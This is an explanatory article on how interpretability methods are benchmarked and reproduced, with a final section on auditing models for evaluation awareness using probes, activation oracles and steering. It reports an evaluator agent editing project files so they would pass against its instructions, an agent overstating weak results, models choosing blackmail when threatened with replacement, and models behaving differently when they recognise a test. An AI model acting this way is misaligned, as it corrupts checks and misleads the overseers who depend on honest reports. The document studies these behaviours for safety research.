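Researchers who download a dictionary or build a circuit graph still have to decide whether it is any good. Ideally they would compare it with the mechanism the model uses, but nobody knows that mechanism for a trained language model. If two methods pick different attention heads for the same task, researchers have no known correct answer to check them against.

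Researchers have tried three ways around this problem. Some build models whose mechanisms they know in advance. Others intervene on a proposed mechanism in a real model and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A third group ignores the mechanism and measures whether a method helps with a practical task, such as steering. None has solved the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists evaluation among the field's open problems and proposes judging claims on five separate dimensions.

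### Models with a known mechanism

Tracr compiles a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know the exact circuit, including which head or MLP performs each step. But Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that compiled weights look unlike trained ones. A method that works on compiled weights may therefore fail on a trained model.

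*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise by training new transformers to follow compiled circuits, with a penalty on any component outside the circuit that affects the output. The resulting weights and activations resemble those of ordinary models. The collection has 85 such models, plus one trained on a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2. All the models are tiny; the last has six layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, compared with 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small.

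Researchers can also use known circuits to score explanations. Khan and colleagues labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits and asked language-model agents to work out what each component does by forming hypotheses and testing them with code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct role label from five options for 79 per cent of components, though an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44 per cent, because 72 of the components have that label. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the overall task correctly for 83 per cent of circuits. On free-text descriptions of the components, no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1. Khan and colleagues left out the famous GPT-2 circuit because an agent might remember the published answer.

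### How MIB scores a circuit

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on four real models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and one InterpBench-style model. The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about a colour that the prompt has just stated, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The benchmark skips tasks that a model can't do, so it tests GPT-2 small only on IOI.

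Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt. For IOI, it replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. To test a circuit, the software runs the original prompt but gives every component outside the circuit the activation it had on the counterfactual. It then measures the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Faithfulness is

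(circuit score − empty score) / (full-model score − empty score)

where the empty score comes from a run in which every component has its counterfactual activation. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

A larger circuit usually does better, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections, and calculate two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. Here is an example with two invented methods and fewer sizes:

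| Share of connections kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.70 |

For A, the CPR is the sum of four strips, each as wide as the gap between two sizes and as high as the average of its two ends:

0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.86

Method B has a faithfulness of 2 because some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them favors that answer more strongly than the full model does. B scores better than A on CPR but worse on CMD. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid. CPR is suited to finding the components that help with a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including the components that hurt its performance.

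### Which methods found the best circuits

Activation patching tests one connection at a time, so it needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

effect ≈ (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are the activations on the two prompts and m is the logit difference. If an activation changes by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. The slope may change between the two activations, so variants called EAP-IG average it over several points in between. One variant interpolates the input embeddings and the other interpolates the activations themselves. Mask optimisation takes a different approach and trains a mask that removes as many connections as possible while keeping the model's behaviour. The mask method in MIB is uniform gradient sampling (UGS).

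The table gives some of the CMD results. The last column is for the model with a known circuit and shows how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one. Higher is better in that column, and random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Llama, IOI | Llama, colours | Llama, easy science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
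| Activation patching | 0.02 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| UGS | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask optimisation work best, and the inputs variant of EAP-IG scored highest on average. Methods that select whole nodes did worse, partly because MIB counts all of a selected node's outgoing connections toward the circuit's size.

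Activation patching measures each effect exactly, but it did worse than random on the known circuit and scored 0.49 on IOI in Qwen, where both EAP-IG variants scored 0.02 or less. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. It also measures the effect of each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The methods also rank differently on the known circuit than on the real models. The inputs variant, the overall winner, only ties for sixth on the known circuit. A version of EAP that replaces activations with averages comes second, although on IOI in GPT-2 its CMD is 0.29, almost ten times that of ordinary EAP. Part of that gap arises because MIB's test replaces activations with counterfactual ones, which favours methods that search for circuits in the same way.

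Earlier work had found this kind of dependence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of IOI in which different combinations of replacement method and metric identified different subsets of the heads, and none identified the whole known circuit. The paper also warns that a test can overstate a circuit's quality if it keeps all the outgoing connections of a chosen component, because the component can then use connections that the method never identified.

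### Swapping one variable between runs

MIB's second track tests how well methods locate where a model stores a particular quantity. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a researcher has found where the model represents the carry, copying only that part of the activation from the 30 + 47 run into the 17 + 25 run should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

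The methods differ in what they swap. The simplest copies the whole vector, and another learns which of its plain dimensions to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions, using the predicted answers as training data. With a single direction d of length one, the new activation is

h_new = h + (d · h′ − d · h) d

Suppose h = (1, 2), h′ = (4, 3.5) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The components of h and h′ along d are 2.2 and 5.2, so the swap adds 3d to h and gives (2.8, 4.4). Copying the first coordinate of h′ into h would give (4, 2).

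These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer | A city's continent | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77% | 75% | 54% |
| Selected plain dimensions | 66% | 68% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 58% | 64% | 38% |
| Whole vector | 46% | 53% | 35% |

DAS did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the right answers. SAE features did no better than plain dimensions when the same procedure selected both. The SAEs tested came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which many researchers use.

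The low scores for the carry variable are hard to interpret. The methods may have missed it, or the model may add numbers without using one. MIB scores how well a model fits a human hypothesis, and a poor fit doesn't show whether the method or the hypothesis is wrong.

### What the 2025 shared task improved

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight circuit methods from three teams and two variable methods from one team. One team combined the scores of several existing methods, and its best version is the hybrid ensemble in the table below. Another team dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data and improved how it selected the rest.

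Arad and colleagues say their results come from the private test set, but their baseline figures are identical to those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set. The table therefore gives both baselines for CPR on IOI.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG inputs, public set | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| EAP-IG inputs, private set | 1.89 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 2.04 |
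| Better selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – |

Better selection improves on the private baseline for Llama but not for the three smaller models. The hybrid ensemble still improves on that baseline, though the team submitted it for only three model-task combinations. On the colour questions in Llama, better selection raised CPR from 1.05 to 1.22 but worsened CMD from 0.14 to 0.45.

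The variable track had larger gains. Adding a non-linear step to DAS raised the score for a city's continent in Llama from 75 to 84 per cent, and for its country from 58 to 70. It didn't help with the carry, scoring 53 per cent against 54 for plain DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible method can learn to compute a variable that the model doesn't use, much as a probe can learn a task by itself. They ask for more controls before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model.

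### A leaderboard score of 5.6

By September 2026 a new method led the circuit leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 5.6 for the method, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method gives every component a score. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, keeps mostly the highest-scoring components, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference. It therefore trains directly on the quantity that CPR measures, at all circuit sizes.

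Circuits that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means these circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They may be useful for finding components that help with a task, but they don't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested the released circuits on MIB's twelve combinations and attributes most of their CPR advantage over its own method to this overshoot. It reports an average CMD of about 0.92 for the released circuits and 0.24 for its own method. Random circuits score about 0.7 in MIB's own tests. The comparison isn't independent, and it uses whole heads and MLPs, whereas the leaderboard entry selects connections. Even so, a gap this large shows that the top CPR score is little evidence of how closely a circuit matches the model. Researchers can still tune to the metric, because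 MIB's private test set only prevents tuning to particular prompts.

Arora and colleagues criticise CPR because it has no upper limit and hardly rewards small circuits, which are usually what researchers want. Circuits with less than 10 per cent of the connections account for only a tenth of the horizontal axis, and a random ranking gets about 0.25 just because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often a circuit still scores the right answer above the alternative, which can't exceed 100 per cent. It plots circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts as much as the range from 10 to 100.

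They also extend the benchmark to single neurons and SAE features and add eight tasks, calling the extended version MIB+. This addresses MIB's restriction to circuits made of much larger components, a limitation that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also notes. But all the added settings use Llama-3.1-8B.

### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

AxBench, published in 2025, compares ways of steering a model and finds, as its subtitle puts it, that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Mueller and colleagues consider their own result on SAE features consistent with this. Both benchmarks start from concepts the researchers chose in advance, so neither tests whether SAEs help people find concepts they weren't looking for.

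SAEBench is the standard test suite for comparing SAEs with one another. Its best-known finding is that SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately don't reliably do better on practical tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of its tests and recommends dropping two. One is targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse. The other is spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting features can remove a bias from a probe. When these tests removed 500 features, scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. If the scores were reliable, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse.

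Chanin also ran each test five times on the same SAE. With 50 features removed, targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 to be reliably separated by a single run of each. The most dependable test, sae-probes, trains small classifiers on SAE features for 113 datasets. It can detect a difference of 0.008 when each classifier uses five features.

Even that test had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each. On several of the other tests, a different variant scored best with each seed. A small improvement reported from a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

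Synthetic data avoids some of this noise because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from a fixed set of features that overlap and depend on one another, as features in a language model probably do. Chanin's audit relies on this benchmark, so its verdict depends partly on how realistic his own synthetic data is. In a separate synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three common kinds of SAE explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The test was a hard case, with 3,200 features packed into vectors of 100 numbers, but it shows why good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

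### Whether the rankings hold for larger models

Every model in MIB can run on a single GPU, but some methods still take too much time or memory at this scale. Mueller and colleagues left out any run that took more than a week, which excluded activation patching on Gemma and Llama. UGS, a mask-optimisation method, didn't fit on an 80 GB GPU for the larger models, even with one prompt at a time. The good results for mask optimisation in the original benchmark therefore come from models with at most half a billion parameters. The method that now leads the benchmark is also a mask method, and it does run on Llama-3.1-8B.

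The ranking of methods also changes within MIB. On the colour questions, the activations variant of EAP-IG has the best CMD on Qwen, the inputs variant on Gemma, and plain EAP on Llama. The differences are small and the test set has only 50 questions, so some of the variation may be noise. Either way, these results are a poor basis for predicting which method would perform best on a 70-billion-parameter model.

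Testing this would take more engineering than new theory. The prompts and scoring code are public, and scoring a circuit needs only forward passes. Finding one is harder, because attribution methods need gradients, which the tools built on fast inference engines don't provide. A lab with enough GPUs to run Hugging Face's code on a 70-billion-parameter model could start with IOI and the two methods that need the least compute, EAP and the inputs variant of EAP-IG.

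## Whether published experiments can be rerun

Anyone can recompute a MIB score, but most interpretability findings come from single papers, and whether others can rerun the experiments depends on what the researchers included in their repositories. Reviewers rarely have time to try. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI system try to rerun 30 projects, and almost every project failed at least one reproducibility check.

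### An evaluator that runs the code

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code, and answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions. To assess coherence, it checks, for example, whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the report gives error bars. For reproducibility, it checks whether the code runs and whether a second run gives the same results. For generalisability, it checks whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model or new data.

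An agent in a fresh session does the second run with the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the new numbers with the old ones and accepts a deviation of up to 5 per cent.

An AI research agent produced twenty of the projects. Ten of these replicated known results, and ten were open-ended studies of questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten projects were repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. Human judges worked through the same checklist.

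| | Agent replications | Agent open-ended studies | Human-written repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that passed the check on error bars or significance | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Evaluator's agreement with the judges | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Judges' average time per project | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

Over 90 per cent of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure. The judges found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and found 51 more. When Bai and colleagues withheld the code from MechEvalAgent or prevented it from running the code, its agreement with the judges fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent, and it marked too many items as failures.

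The figure of 51 conflicts with an appendix, where the averages per project imply about 137 problems that only the evaluator found. That is close to 138, the combined total for the judges and the evaluator, so the appendix's averages may be based on the wrong total.

The headline failure rates depend on strict rules. A project fails a category if it fails any item in it, and an item passes only if the evaluator passes it in all three runs. One of the reproducibility checks is for redundant code, and the evaluator and judges agreed on it only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. A project can therefore fail on reproducibility even if its results hold up. The coherence failures may be due to a single item, the check on error bars or significance, which 80 per cent of projects failed.

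An agent made two thirds of the 30 projects, so "over 90 per cent" isn't an estimate for published research. It does imply that at most two projects passed every reproducibility check, which means at least eight of the ten human-written repositories failed at least one. The three judges also co-wrote the paper, and each project had only one judge, so their high marks for the evaluator's explanations (above 4.7 out of 5) are weak evidence.

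The failures described in human-written repositories are mostly omissions. One repository, for a method that removes concepts from a model, had no code for the probe analysis and adversarial attacks reported in the paper, so anyone checking those experiments would have to write new code. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook that wouldn't open because of an unclosed brace. All the generalisability failures were in human-written repositories, partly because the demonstration code was written for particular architectures. These failures don't show that the papers' findings are wrong.

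### A correlation of 0.66 that became 0.72

In one replication, the agent looked for the circuit that completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of the circuit's quality. The rerun produced an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72. The 5 per cent rule allowed only values from 0.63 to 0.69, so the project failed in all three evaluations.

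The cause was one line of code:

```python
for ex in examples[:20]:
```

The agent had computed the correlation on the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. The rerun followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The human judge didn't notice the problem.

Chance could easily produce this difference. If each example contributes one point, the usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.66 on 20 points runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, so the rerun doesn't contradict the finding. The original figure was too imprecise to report to two decimal places, and an error bar would have shown this.

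Some projects had a worse problem, which was that their results did not support their conclusions. Rerunning the code alone would not reveal this. In the IOI replication, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The judges also caught an error that the evaluator missed. An agent had presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as support across a whole task, but the score came from translation alone.

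### Why the same code gives different numbers

Even complete code can give different results on another machine because of rounding, and a small sum is enough to show it. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can store only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the same three numbers in two orders:

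| Order | After the first addition | Final result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the two small numbers are added to each other first, and their sum is big enough to round the result up. In the second row, they are added one at a time, and each is lost to rounding. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

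A model performs sums like this constantly. In the earlier two-GPU example, each GPU first added up the contributions of its own neurons. With four GPUs, the groups are smaller and the rounding happens in different places. Batch size has a similar effect, because GPU programs divide a sum differently depending on the size of their input. According to *LLM-42* (2026), this changes the order of addition in matrix multiplications, attention, normalisation and the all-reduce between GPUs.

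Yuan and colleagues measured the consequences for four models on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so every set-up should have produced the same text. For AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer steps than BF16.

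| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer and so have more chances to diverge. Each divergence starts where two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one set-up, but 46.64 and 46.65 per cent on another. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90 per cent of the first model's answers diverged at some point when run in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

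These experiments measured answers rather than activations, but they have fairly clear implications for interpretability. When a researcher records activations on a fixed prompt, rounding usually changes them only slightly. When the model generates the text, rounding can change a token, and the activations after that token are no longer comparable because the texts differ. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the generated text and recording activations while the model reads it.

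Running everything in FP32 also helps, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before use. It used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4 per cent.

Other causes, such as differences in chat templates and tokenisers, change the experiment itself. A chat template wraps a user's message in the format a model was trained on, and this format differs from model to model. In the prompts Yuan and colleagues used, Qwen2.5's template begins with a system message that identifies the model as Qwen. The DeepSeek template has no system message and ends with a marker that opens the model's reasoning. A script that reads "token 5" therefore reads a different word under each template. Token positions also shift when tokenisers split a word differently or when there is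 an extra beginning-of-sequence token.

Library versions also affect whether an experiment can be rerun. Missing packages and changed interfaces caused many of the crashes that Bai and colleagues found, and TransformerLens' change in weight processing alters some activations without causing a crash. Attention kernels and prefix caching can change the order of computation, which can slightly change the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference may even send a token to another expert. It also cites reports that identical open-weight models perform differently at different providers, which differences in templates, quantisation and serving software could explain. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't separate the effect of quantised weights from that of the other factors.

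### Rhymes, random seeds and other models

A finding can replicate every time in one model and still not appear in another. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the next line. Suppressing those features and adding one for another word changed the rhyme only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time.

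Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders, using one consumer GPU. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, steering worked at exactly one position, as in the original. But that position was the last token before the rhyme word in six combinations and the token before that in the other, never the line break. Steering changed the text in only two combinations, where it raised the new word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85.

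Controls showed that the final token was the only effective position partly because it is close to the output. Random features also had their largest effect there, though it was far smaller. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, without changing the rhyme.

These tests can't rule out planning. Jacopin had to search for features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic traced them back from a completed rhyme, so he may have missed the features that hold a plan. In his last test, which doesn't depend on features, he replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. That is good evidence that these small models don't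 store a usable plan there. The result may not hold for larger models, and Jacopin cites work on Qwen3 models that did find rhyme planning and argues that it emerges with scale.

The original paper doesn't state a steering strength, so Jacopin had to try eight values. The best value ranged from 1 to 25 across the combinations. In one combination, swapping a single added feature changed the effect from 3.5 times the baseline probability to 33,860 times. With a different feature or one fixed strength, he could easily have reported a failure that wasn't evidence about the model.

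There is less evidence on training seeds. Trott also found that heads attending to the previous token appeared earlier and developed faster in larger Pythia models, and that training histories were most similar between models of the same size trained from different seeds. He suggests that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before, are good candidates for a mechanism that generalises, because they help predict text in almost any model. Claims about a particular head number are unlikely to generalise, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

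Some labels don't hold across texts even in the same model. Earlier research described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked it on 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

### AI agents as replicators

MechEvalAgent usually took under half an hour for an agent-made project and about an hour for a human-written one, so agents could make reruns routine. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had their own agent system reproduce 16 published papers. They report that it ran experiments more reliably than Claude Code or an existing AI-scientist system. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 scored the results, but the system's developers ran the comparison themselves. Relying on published papers also creates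 a problem, which Haklay and colleagues examined closely.

Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. Its explanations often matched the experts'. But when they asked the model about the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. The agent hadn't mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so its prior knowledge of the circuit was hard to detect from its answers.

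To test whether the agent used its experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70 per cent of the mix was shuffled, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy barely changed, either because the agent may have relied on memory or because it may still have been able to detect the pattern. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did about as well as the agent, and the results of both varied a lot from run to run.

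Agents also skip the most important tests, which involve changing something inside the model. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 circuits with known mechanisms, and it ran such tests on only 15. It relied on observation for 12, and for the other 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Its descriptions of the overall task were still as accurate as those of the researchers' own agent, which has a fixed testing stage, so a correct explanation doesn't prove that an agent did the experiment.

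Good scores on artificial circuits don't guarantee good results on a real model. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best explanations in Khan and colleagues' benchmark, but it got seven of the ten components wrong in an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B. It often treated a suggestive logit-lens reading as evidence of causation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight components right and the other two partly right.

Agents that evaluate experiments have their own bias. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its file access and tracked changes. Agents seem most useful for finding missing files, broken code and numbers that don't match. A person should still check any claim about a mechanism by looking in the log for an intervention that could have proved it wrong.

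### What a complete recipe records

Each item in this table would have prevented or exposed a failure described above.

| What to record | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of all libraries, and any weight processing | Missing packages and changed interfaces stopped code from running; processed weights give different activations |
| The model that actually loaded, with its revision | One agent's script switched to GPT-2 Medium when another model failed to load, and a human judge took this for an unexplained choice |
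| The exact number format, including any quantisation | "16-bit" can mean BF16 or FP16, which gave different accuracies |
| GPU type and number, batch size, inference engine and attention kernel | Changing the GPUs or the batch size changed the text |
| Token numbers of the full prompt, including the template | Khan and colleagues' agents misread positions because of the beginning-of-sequence token |
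| The text the model generated | After one near-tie, two runs contain different texts |
| Hook, layer, token position, feature and steering strength | Jacopin had to search for a strength the original paper left out |
| Which examples went into each number | A correlation on 20 examples became 0.72 on the full set |
| Error bars, and the number of runs and training seeds | Readers couldn't tell that 0.66 might be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.85 |
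| Results for random components or directions | A "circuit" mattered less than random parts of the model |
| Code for every reported experiment, tested on a clean machine | Probe and attack code was missing, and a notebook didn't open |
| Raw results behind each table | Nobody can settle which of the three running times in Desai and colleagues' paper is right |
| Saved activations for one short prompt | Lin's team found wrong outputs in other engines only by comparing them |

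Most of these items fit in a configuration file that the experiment's code can write. The saved activations are also small. For a five-token prompt, the residual stream at all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B takes 6.6 MB at 16 bits. Before starting the experiment, another researcher can compare the saved activations with those from a fresh run. Small differences everywhere suggest rounding, while a large difference that begins at one layer or token suggests a wrong hook, template or weight file.

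## What open tools change in safety research

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they call the resulting change in behaviour evaluation gaming. In early 2026, Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, to look for both in open-weight models. GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, showed signs of gaming, and Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, showed evaluation awareness. They didn't find the same behaviour in smaller models. The developers of vLLM-Lens cite this result as a reason for building their tool.

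One of AISI's scenarios was a blackmail test from Anthropic, in which a model working as an email agent learns something compromising about the executive who plans to replace it. In about 25 per cent of runs, Kimi K2.5 wrote that the situation might be a test, and it was about as likely to choose blackmail in those runs as in the others. In another group's scenario, about an email on funding, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a test in only about 7 per cent of runs, and its behaviour was again similar whether or not it did so.

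These comparisons need only the transcripts, and they seem to show that Kimi K2.5 was not gaming the test. But the model may have recognised the test in every run and mentioned it in only some. It would then have been aware of the test in both groups of runs, so comparing them could not show whether it was gaming.

Behavioural scores also depend on the test. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured how often models recognise the scenario and adjust their response. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent and GLM 5.1 scored 39 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The 60 per cent can't be compared with the 25 per cent for Kimi K2.5, because the metric and the model version both differ.

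Researchers have to look at a model's activations to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. An Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, describes doing this in the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. By the oracle's estimate, the model recognised the test without mentioning it in a very high share of runs.

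### Probes and oracles in one audit

Auditors used to generate transcripts in vLLM and then load the model a second time in Hugging Face's code to read its activations. vLLM-Lens now works inside Inspect, AISI's open framework for running evaluations, so one run can do both. It also works with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model audits another. UK AISI built its own software for more realistic test environments on top of Petri. A combined run could go like this:

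1. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools. The target model answers through vLLM.
2. vLLM-Lens records the target's residual stream at a chosen layer, such as layer 21.
3. A scorer in Inspect applies a deception probe to the recorded vectors and stores the result with the transcript.
4. An activation oracle receives some of the same vectors and answers a question such as "Does the model think this is a test?"
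5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the behaviour.
6. The researcher repeats the scenario with a steering vector that suppresses evaluation awareness, and again with a control vector.

The most informative transcripts are those in which the target behaves well and never mentions a test but, according to the oracle, recognised that it was being tested. An auditor who read only the text would pass the target.

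The researcher still has to turn many token scores into one score per transcript. Suppose a target writes 500 tokens and lies in ten of them, and the probe gives those ten a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.05. The average is 0.067, hardly more than the 0.05 of an honest answer. Taking the highest score would catch the lie, but it produces more false alarms on long texts. If each honest token has a 0.1 per cent chance of a falsely high score, 39 per cent of honest 500-token answers contain at least one. vLLM-Lens's developers note that researchers usually run probes on a selected subset of tokens, which helps with both problems if the selection is good. An instrumentation recipe should therefore state how the tokens were selected.

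### Steering a model to ignore the test

Steering can change the result of an audit. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, demonstrates this on a model that the researchers trained to behave differently when evaluated. The first of two training steps used documents that described the model as writing Python type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. An ordinary evaluation of the trained model would therefore misrepresent how it writes code for real users. When the researchers added a steering vector to the model's activations, it acted during the evaluation as if it were deployed.

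Type hints are harmless, and the researchers knew the right answer. In a real audit, nobody knows how the model would behave in deployment. If steering changes its behaviour, the vector may have removed the model's suspicion and exposed its usual behaviour, or it may have altered the behaviour directly.

Anthropic has used this method on its closed models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the company's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where evaluation awareness rose during post-training and SAE features related to evaluations became more active. Steering against those features made the model mention tests less often. The system card quoted in Ivanov's thread reports that one steering vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. Random control vectors had much smaller effects, which suggests that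 the vector's meaning caused the change.

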